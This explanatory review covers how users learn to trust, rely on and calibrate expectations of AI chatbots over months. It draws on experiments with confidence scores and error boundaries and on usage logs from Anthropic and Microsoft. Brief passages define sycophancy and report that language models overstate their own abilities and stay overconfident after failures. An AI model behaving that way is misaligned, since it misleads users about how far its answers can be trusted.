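# How people and AI systems adapt to each other over repeated use

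## What changes when people work with AI repeatedly?

Many people now use the same AI system for the same kind of work week after week. The system is usually a chatbot built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Over months, both the person and the system can change. The person learns what the AI is good for, comes to trust it more or less than before, and may gain or lose skill at the work. The developer replaces the model with newer ones, and the product gathers information about the user that shapes its later answers.

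In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an insurance company uses a chatbot to draft a report on each week's claims. The report takes her 120 minutes in week 1 and 90 minutes in week 20. At least seven things may have changed by then, and any of them could account for the 30-minute difference.

| What may have changed | How it could shorten the report by week 20 |
|---|---|
| Her knowledge of the AI | She knows that it misreads the firm's claim codes, so she pastes in a key to them at the start |
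| Her trust in it | She expects a sound draft and works from it without hesitating |
| Her checking | She compares three figures with the source, where she used to compare thirty |
| Her own skill | After twenty reports she knows what belongs in one |
| The tasks she chooses | She gives the chatbot the routine claims and passes the disputed ones to a colleague |
| The AI's stored knowledge of her | The product already holds her preferred layout and her abbreviations |
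| The model | The developer has replaced it with a faster or more accurate one |

Which of these happened matters a good deal to her employer. If she has learned to brief the AI well, the half hour is a real saving and will probably last. If she has stopped checking, she may be letting through errors that nobody has found yet. And if the developer has released a better model, a colleague who first opens the chatbot in week 20 will save about as much time on the first day.

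A *learning effect* is a change in results or behaviour that comes from earlier experience with the task or the AI. The analyst's better briefing and her better sense of what a claims report needs are learning effects, but the new model is not. Her briefing draws on her *mental model*, meaning a person's working beliefs about what an AI does well, where it fails and how it responds. *Tenure* is how long a person has used a given AI product, in time or in sessions. It is a poor measure of learning because all seven changes can happen during twenty weeks of tenure. There may also be a *novelty effect*, a temporary change in use, effort or attitude because a tool is new. An analyst who spent part of week 1 playing with the chatbot would look faster later even if she had learned nothing.

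*Personalisation* means changing an AI's behaviour for one user on the basis of that user's data. *Memory* is a product feature that stores information from earlier sessions and supplies it to the model in later ones. An AI that adapts to its user may also show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In *co-adaptation*, the person and the AI each change in response to the other. This happens in a small way if the analyst keeps asking for shorter tables, the memory feature stores the preference, and she then stops mentioning tables because they arrive short.

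### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust* is a person's attitude or expectation that the AI will serve their goal when they cannot be certain it will. *Reliance* is the act of accepting the AI's output, delegating to it or leaving it unchecked. In *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about a machine shape a person's trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

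How much people use a system does not always reflect how much they trust it. An operator may trust a controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. By contrast, in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who doubted the AI's accuracy but relied on it anyway, because it was private and always available. A manager who sees staff accept nearly every draft therefore cannot conclude that they trust the AI, since they may be short of time.

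Trust and reliance also need to be measured differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which varies from case to case. A questionnaire can therefore capture someone's trust but miss how they treat a particular answer. Conversation logs show what users write next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Even a decision that matches the AI's advice may not show reliance, because the person might have reached it alone.

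*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the AI is on a particular task. Reliability can vary between tasks, so a chatbot may summarise claims almost without error and still be bad at guessing which of them will end in court. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's output, or delegating to it, when the AI is wrong and the person could have done better. If the analyst accepts a wrong figure that she would also have got wrong herself, the report suffers, but she has not over-relied by this definition. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how the analyst would have done alone to establish over-reliance.

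### Working with the AI and working without it

A person's *unaided performance* is how well they do the task without the AI, and it can change independently of how well the person and the AI do together.

Suppose an analyst takes 120 minutes to finish a report with a chatbot in week 1, and would have taken 180 without it. By week 20 she finishes the same kind of report in 90 minutes with the chatbot, but we can't tell from this how long she would now take alone. It might be 150 minutes if the practice has taught her the job, or 210 if the chatbot has been doing the parts she used to practise.

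In the happier case, the chatbot saves her an hour in week 20, as it did in week 1. In the other case, it saves her two hours, and anyone who compared her work with and without the chatbot that week would conclude that it had become twice as useful to her. But only half of the extra hour comes from working faster with the chatbot. The rest comes from working more slowly without it, because she has lost skill. A larger time saving is therefore not necessarily good news, and detecting the lost skill requires records of her unaided performance from both weeks.

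### Within a session, across sessions, across model versions

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. Within a session, the model draws on the earlier conversation, so its tenth answer may suit the user better than its first. Meanwhile, the user corrects mistakes and rephrases requests.

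Over days or weeks of sessions, people practise, forget, settle into habits and pick up tricks from colleagues. The product's memory keeps only some information from one session to the next.

The third scale spans model versions, where the developer makes the changes. Someone who started using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on 9 June 2026 would have entered week 20 on 20 October. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list several changes in that period. Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 on the first day, suspended access to it three days later and began restoring access on 1 July. By 7 October it had also launched Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In July it replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation, and in August it extended memory to Cowork, its mode for larger tasks.

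Some users can put off a new version by choosing an older model from a menu, while others are switched automatically. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for people on ChatGPT's free plan in August 2026 and moved them to GPT-6 Luna in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). When the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations automatically continued with newer models.

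A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, spent reasoning at two of its settings. It also reduced the time at the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. A researcher who compared users' results from the first and last weeks of January would have recorded the same model name both times, despite the change.

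A person's mental model of an AI system describes the version she was using when she formed it. If the developer then improves the system and she does not notice, her trust becomes miscalibrated even though her attitude has not changed.

### Why one session cannot answer a question about months

In a typical single-session experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to use the AI, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results an hour or two later. This design is strong for measuring the AI's immediate effect on people's work, but it cannot show the effect of five months of use, even with more participants.

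Mitchell and colleagues use the term longitudinal effects for impacts that grow, or only appear, as an interaction continues over a longer period. In their main example, which concerns safety, a user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation may only be curious, but the same ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so one very long session is no substitute for ten weeks of use.

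Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people's goals shift. In a single session, a participant has the goal that the experimenter set. The analyst's choice of tasks is one of the seven things that may have changed by week 20, but it cannot change in a study that assigns the tasks. Memory from earlier sessions cannot build up either. The model usually stays the same throughout, and if the tool is new to the participants, any novelty effect is at its strongest.

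Comparing beginners with recruits who have already used the AI for five months would introduce a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks observed differ from those not observed. Many people who found the AI useless will have given up before the five months were over, and those who stayed may have been better at this kind of work from the start. The choice of tasks can also distort the comparison. If experienced users hand over only the jobs that the AI does well, their success rate will rise even if they do each job no better than before.

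A *longitudinal study* measures the same people or teams several times, so it doesn't have to compare veterans with beginners. But participants drop out, and those who remain may differ from those who left. By week 20, the analyst has used the AI for longer and the model has also changed, so a study has to hold one of these constant, or vary it independently, to distinguish their effects.

### Where the questions came from

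Research on trust in automation began with machines that people relied on too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Researchers call inappropriate reliance like the crew's *misuse*, and the rejection of a machine's capabilities *disuse*.

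In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The Nth airframe took about bN^(−1/3) hours, where b is the number of hours for the first, so each doubling of N cut the hours by about a fifth. *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* describes how strongly this finding impressed the economist Kenneth Arrow. In his 1962 paper, Arrow concluded that learning comes from experience in solving new problems, not from repetition alone. A learning curve like Wright's tracks the fall in hours without separating its causes, and the analyst's half hour has the same problem.

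Research on human-robot teamwork went further in letting both partners adapt. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) surveys this research, including a formal model of mutual adaptation between people and robots that Nikolaidis and colleagues published in 2016, and related work going back to 2005. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) lists several methods, including training in which the partners swap roles to build a shared mental model of the task, and control schemes that weigh the person's input against the robot's own plan. The usual aim was smoother teamwork on a given task.

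### Most documented adaptation runs one way

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, sorted fifty works on collaboration between people and AI by who adapts to whom. In 23, neither side adapts, because the design covers a single encounter. In 12, people adapt to the AI, for example by forming a mental model from descriptions of its behaviour. In 8, the AI adapts to people, for example by learning a user's preferences from their edits to its drafts. Only 7 of the 27 works that involve adaptation deal with mutual adaptation.

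These counts come from a selective sample. Moghaddam and Alipour narrowed 124 candidates to 44, then added six more by following citations. They aimed to cover the range of mechanisms rather than the whole literature. Their criteria favoured work relevant to adaptive collaboration, so the sample probably overstates how often researchers study adaptation. Few of the seven mutual cases closely resemble an analyst working with a chatbot. They include human-robot learning, an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground, and a theoretical account of how AI and whole populations shape each other.

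The counts also don't show that adaptation in everyday use mostly runs one way, because a study that measures only the person cannot detect changes in the AI. Only 11 of the fifty works follow an interaction beyond a single episode, yet Moghaddam and Alipour argue that mutual adaptation and the loss of skill are properties of how an interaction develops over time, which a single episode cannot reveal.

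## How do people learn what an AI can and cannot do?

Each task a person gives an AI also tests what it can do. She compares the result with what she expected and revises her expectation before the next task. If the insurance analyst thinks her chatbot has an even chance of summarising a claim correctly, and the summary is right, she will think the next one slightly more likely to be right.

Psychologists have a standard formula for this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

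T(new) = T(old) + a × (outcome − T(old))

T is the probability the analyst gives to the chatbot being right. The outcome is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the part in brackets measures how much the result surprised her. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how much that surprise changes her next estimate.

The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.2 for successes, but she reacts twice as strongly to failures.

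| Claim | Chatbot's summary | Calculation | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 0.60 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.60) | 0.68 |
| 3 | Right | 0.68 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.68) | 0.744 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.744 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.744) | about 0.45 |

Each success moves her less than the one before, because it surprises her less. The single failure then leaves her below her starting point. If she had used the same rate of 0.2 for failures, she would have ended at about 0.60.

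If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the unequal rates will also make her underestimate it in the long run, however many summaries she reads. Her expectation, T, will settle around the value where the average rise from successes, 0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − T), equals the average fall from failures, 0.1 × 0.4 × T. That value is about 0.82.

### Reinterpreting an AI's confidence

The rule in this form gives the analyst one expectation for everything the chatbot does. She would do better with a clue about which answers are right. Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, but these scores can be misleading. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading scores.

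Two hundred people recruited online each completed 50 trials. On each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether it was. The AI was correct on half the trials. Because the colours actually had equal numbers of dots, participants could do well only by learning how the confidence scores related to whether the AI was correct.

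Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. They drew the AI's confidence scores from distributions whose centres are the typical scores in the table.

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
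| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. In the overconfident condition, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed condition was much harder because a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong.

To describe how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two adjustable quantities:

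log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

In this equation, c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The baseline b raises or lowers that estimate regardless of c, and w is the weight the participant gives c. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. After each trial, b changes by a × (outcome − v), as in the simple rule, and w changes by the same kind of step multiplied by log(c / (1 − c)). The model has separate learning rates for b and w, and for trials on which the AI was right or wrong.

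The model suggests that participants initially thought an AI reporting 50% confidence was about 65% likely to be right. By the last trial, average b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one. With those values, participants would judge an AI reporting 50% confidence to be 13% likely to be right in the first condition and 92% likely in the second.

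People seem to adjust more after whichever outcome is more informative, and that is not always a failure. In the overconfident condition, b changed faster when the AI was wrong (a learning rate of 0.46) than when it was right (0.29). In the underconfident condition, b changed faster when the AI was right (0.51) than when it was wrong (0.14). The analyst's rates of 0.2 and 0.4 are therefore only an illustration.

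In the reversed condition, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Like everyone else, they had started out expecting high confidence to mean a right answer. By the end their average w was close to zero, which means they had stopped using the scores but had not learned to treat high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer.

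The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements, so it summarises the behaviour fairly well, though a good fit does not prove that people's minds work this way. The conditions also made learning unusually easy, because feedback was immediate, mistakes were frequent, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer would have been 97% accurate. The median participant finished in about nine minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the learning would have lasted. Participants, unlike the analyst, also could not check an answer for themselves.

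Of the four conditions, overconfidence probably matters most for users of chatbots. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models overestimate their ability to solve tasks. All the models tested remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Users who trust such a model's confidence will rely on the model too much, but they can probably learn to discount its confidence if they find out when it was wrong.

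### The error boundary

Often there is no confidence score, so the user has to judge from the task whether the AI will succeed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A medical system might fail on young patients with low blood pressure and succeed on everyone else. A doctor who knows this can overrule it for those patients and accept its advice for the rest.

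Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an AI's limits through a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its verdict or pressed a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could not learn to spot defects themselves, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

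Learning where an AI fails can be slow even when the boundary is simple, as one player's record shows. The AI, Marvin, failed on every small circle. The player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned about those separately. After another mistake on a small red circle, she began overruling Marvin on small circles of any colour, and from about round 45 she played perfectly.

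Players scored lower when the boundaries were more complicated, for example when Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles rather than on red squares alone. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, since each feature adds possible explanations for a mistake.

Random errors did more damage. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in its weak area and never outside it. But when it failed on 85% of the objects inside the area and 15% of those outside, the share of players making the right choice stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Outside the weak area, accepting Marvin's verdict was now worth only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), down from 4, so even a player who knew the boundary had little to gain from using it.

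Bansal and colleagues had 25 workers in each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. They may also have removed some workers who were trying but learned slowly, in which case the results overstate how easily people learn.

People also struggle to learn how an AI's ability differs between familiar subjects. In Kelly, Kumar and colleagues' *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), 203 people received 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions a teammate, either an AI or a person of similar accuracy, had answered correctly. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the teammate's real score.

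People who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but the estimates never became fully accurate. They also expected an AI's abilities to vary less across subjects than a person's. When a low-scoring AI disappointed them, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

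### Generalising from a few answers

No one can test a chatbot on everything, so users have to guess how it will do on other tasks based on the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

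For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and did not change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer. A program trained on their responses estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Its predictions also suggest that people take difficulty into account. They learn little about a model's ability in chemistry when it answers an easy question about colour correctly, but are more likely to revise their estimate of that ability when it gets the colour question wrong.

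It is sensible to infer from a person's answer to one question how well they will answer related ones, but this can go wrong with an AI. People became more confident in the arithmetic of the language model Llama 2 after seeing it answer an economics question that involved a calculation, but it then failed a plain arithmetic problem.

As a result, a more capable model can produce worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the first only for arithmetic, yet trust the second with all mathematics and get more wrong answers from it. They found some evidence of this among eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users would rely on any model they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst if they required 99% certainty.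 However, the differences at 99% were tiny, and the expectations came from the trained program rather than directly from people. Much newer models have replaced all eight, so the ranking is now of historical interest.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge what AI can do because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On a set of 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

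Practice did not fully correct this. In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When it was presented as an impersonal black box, 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that a humanlike manner makes an AI's abilities harder to learn.

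Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more like a human misunderstanding than others. For example, a parent who asked which car seat to buy might be told where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or be recommended baby food, which is a stranger one. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

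*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and made one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid only slightly less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones (23 cents against 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

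Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. They had arranged the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. If this is right, people can get used to an AI with strange weaknesses as long as the weaknesses are obvious. The experiment did not test this idea, because it did not vary how obvious the weaknesses were. The strange errors, which were failures on simple diagrams, still lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on harder diagrams did.

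### Learning about 16 AI teammates

Participants in these experiments mostly worked alone on tasks the researchers had set. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a workplace, where people choose among several AI systems and argue about what to do with their answers. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 games with 16 AI agents. The agents' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%, and players at first knew only their nicknames, such as Magicarp.

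In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team lost points if that answer was wrong. A team could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. After the opening words of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

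Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Still, 73% of mutings came later than the best possible moment, and only 9% came exactly on time. This is a harsh standard because the best moment depends on the AI's future mistakes, and a team has to see some mistakes before deciding to mute it.

In the other part, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterward. Choosing perfectly between the two AIs would have reached only 77.6%.

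Teams also got better at this over the rounds, as inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18%. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues point out that teams deferring blindly would have stayed near 50%. Teams also drafted the agents roughly in order of their actual performance, more clearly in the in-person tournament than online.

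Some of this improvement may be a selection effect, because the tournaments ended in knockout rounds that eliminated weaker teams. The surviving teams also drafted their AIs under different rules, and the questions had a new theme in each game. The pace of learning is also uncertain, because the paper mentions four rounds in one place and a seventh in another.

By the end, players still judged some things poorly. They tended to favour explanations that contained quotations, though quotations did little to indicate whether an answer was right. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its mistake in 64.5% of cases, though there were only 31 such cases.

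### What gets in the way

In nearly all these experiments, people soon found out whether the AI had been right. The analyst may not learn that a summary left out an important detail until a customer complains months later, and by then she may not remember how she used the chatbot. If nobody complains, she may count the bad summary as a success.

People's own choices can also limit what they learn about an AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, participants saw only how the helper they chose had done, so someone who stopped choosing the AI early learned nothing more about it. Similarly, a team that muted an AI could no longer see how well it would have interrupted.

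Rare errors are hard to learn about even with perfect feedback. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot fails on every claim involving two insurers, and that these make up one claim in fifty. After twenty claims, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that the analyst has not seen any of them. Under the simple rule, twenty successes would have raised her expectation from 0.5 to above 0.99, which is about right for ordinary claims but far too high for claims involving two insurers.

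Learning what an AI can do is hardest when its ability varies between tasks that look alike to the user, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in wording, formatting or the length of the supplied text can turn success into failure in ways that are hard to predict. A new model version may also move the boundary a user has learned. If a user cannot see what separates the good cases from the bad, errors appear at random both in the tasks she trusts the AI with and in those she doesn't, much as they did in the version of Marvin's game where players barely improved.

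## Do people get better at using AI over months?

Learning is harder to measure over months of ordinary use than in an experiment, because nobody controls the tasks. One large source of evidence is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

For the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from the Claude app and another million from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The conversations took place between 5 and 12 February. Anthropic found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for everyone else.

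Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. Success is one of a set of measures, introduced in the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), that Anthropic produces by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A transcript doesn't show whether the code still worked the next day or whether the analyst's manager sent the report back. The measure may also favour people who write clearly, since Claude can more easily tell whether a clear request was met.

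### What the controls remove

Experienced users might succeed more often only because they ask for things that Claude does well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new users succeed in 80% of coding requests and 60% of legal ones, and that experienced users do 3 points better at each. If new users split their requests evenly between the two, they succeed 70% of the time. If 60% of experienced users' requests are for coding and 40% are legal, they succeed 75% of the time. The overall gap is then 5 points, of which 2 come from the choice of tasks.

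Anthropic removed this part of the gap by comparing users doing the same kind of task. It matched conversations to a standard US list of occupational tasks and to narrower groups of similar requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and then added further controls.

| Comparison | Gap in success | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points | Nothing |
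| Same task and group of requests | About 3 points | Differences in what people ask for |
| Also the same model, type of use and country | About 4 points | Differences in which Claude model people choose, whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal use, and where they live |

The gap grows again in the last row. This can happen if experienced users more often choose settings in which success is rarer, for example if they use AI more for work and work requests fail more often than personal ones. Comparing users within the same setting then reveals an advantage that the mix of settings had hidden.

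The controls can also remove real learning. People get better at using AI when they stop asking Claude for things it does badly, or learn when to switch to a stronger model. Comparisons within one task and one model leave out both improvements, so the 4 points could understate what people learn as well as overstate it.

### What experienced users do differently

In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to work through several rounds with it and less likely to give it an instruction and leave the rest to it. Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users would instead hand over whole tasks more often. People can go back and forth with Claude without checking its answers, and these figures don't measure how carefully anyone checked.

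Experienced users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, versus 44% for the newest users. Their requests were harder by one measure, as the schooling needed to understand a prompt rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up. The types of request with the longest-standing users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

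These differences could arise because people gradually discover more demanding uses, or just as easily because programmers and researchers signed up first and have always used Claude this way.

### Why the gap may not be learning

Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical than later ones. Its controls compare coding requests with other coding requests, but they don't adjust for whether the user is a programmer. An experienced programmer may describe a bug better than a beginner on her first day with Claude.

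People who found Claude disappointing may also have left. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group give up within six months, the average among those who remain rises to about 73%, although nobody has improved. That three-point rise is as large as the gap Anthropic found within tasks. Memory could also contribute to the gap, since Claude may have more useful information about people who have used it longer, and none of the listed controls covers this.

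A sample from one week cannot separate the effect of experience from differences between earlier and later joiners, because everyone in it with six months' tenure had also joined before mid-August 2025. With records of the same users from both August and February, Anthropic could compare each person's results over time, so lasting differences between people, such as occupation, would not distort the comparison. The records would also show how well people who later stopped using Claude had been doing. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between those months, so it would still need to compare first-week users from August and February to see how much the newer models contributed to any improvement.

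Anthropic wrote in March that it would be able to separate these explanations better over time, but the June 2026 edition did not extend the comparison. For that edition, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their usage and included tenure only as a control, as a rough indicator of enthusiasm. In the survey, 68% said they learn more with AI, but this is self-reported, and learning more about a subject is different from learning to use Claude. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed its last update as 26 June.

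Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) later followed individual employees at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, they found that employees' own output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise therefore can't be explained by more productive employees being the ones who adopted the tools, but it could reflect improvements in the tools as well as learning. By August, AI agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, so the employees were not practising with a tool that stayed the same.

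### Following the same users

Microsoft's records are less encouraging about learning through use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 people who used the chatbot Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new to it. They also sampled people with few and many active days in roughly equal numbers, because occasional users would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest.

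Individuals changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and they completed 0–2% more of their tasks. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. The people who would become heavy users already wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks before they had much practice.

This is evidence against attributing Anthropic's gap mostly to learning, though Copilot in 2024 was a different product with different users. At the start of the period, 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, which leave little to learn. Hicke and Tomlinson also had trouble measuring success. They used a language model to label tasks as complete, but two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other on only 62% of it. In a second set of conversations, the "incomplete" label often meant that the user had no definite task and had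 only typed something like "Hi". Labels this noisy could hide a modest improvement. If Claude's judgements of success have a similar flaw, Anthropic's experienced users may appear more successful partly because they more often arrive with a definite task.

The Copilot records also show that a population of users can appear to learn even when individual users barely do. Over the six months, requests to write text rose from 6% to 12% of conversations and simple lookups fell to 49%. Most of this change came from newcomers who differed from earlier users. At Anthropic, newcomers were more casual than earlier users, so their arrival made the user base look less sophisticated over time.

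Changes in how people write prompts are hard to interpret for the same reason. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary, and the largest change was a drop of 14.9 percentage points in prompts that spelled out the action the user wanted. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users had come to expect the system to work out what they meant. That is plausible, and the expectation would often have been correct by 2025, but the comparison does not track the same people.

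Individual habits seem to form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what each opening prompt asked for from the wording of the request, such as "please write me a". Users settled on a small set of wordings within a few sessions and used them for many different tasks. Wordings from a user's early sessions were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. People who tried more varied wordings early on kept using the chatbot for longer, although researchers can't tell from the logs whether the variety was the reason.

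Someone who finds a wording that works has little reason to change it, so a stable habit isn't necessarily a bad one. Zhu and colleagues measured users' wording rather than their results, so the users may have learned most of what they needed in the first few sessions, or they may have stopped learning too soon. Users went back to experimenting when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that settled habits can still change.

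### Learning through repair

Large logs show little about what people do when an answer fails. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the complete ChatGPT histories that 36 undergraduates at one American university shared. They contained 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats, from December 2022 to January 2024. Two researchers coded 1,882 messages by hand, GPT-4o applied their categories to the rest, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

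Ammari and colleagues use the term *repair literacy* for the ability to diagnose an AI's failures, negotiate with it and recover. One chemical engineering student checked ChatGPT's derivation step by step, noticed it had left out density, and supplied the right equation. Other students overrode the AI's choices ("no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code"), rejected an answer before restating the request, or became more commanding, as if ChatGPT were holding the answer back. When a broad question failed, students usually narrowed it by adding a constraint or pasting in the exact error message.

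Some of these repairs were based on mistaken ideas about the system. Students described ChatGPT as having forgotten something when it had probably run out of room for the earlier conversation. The idea was still useful, because it led them to give it the information again or start a new chat.

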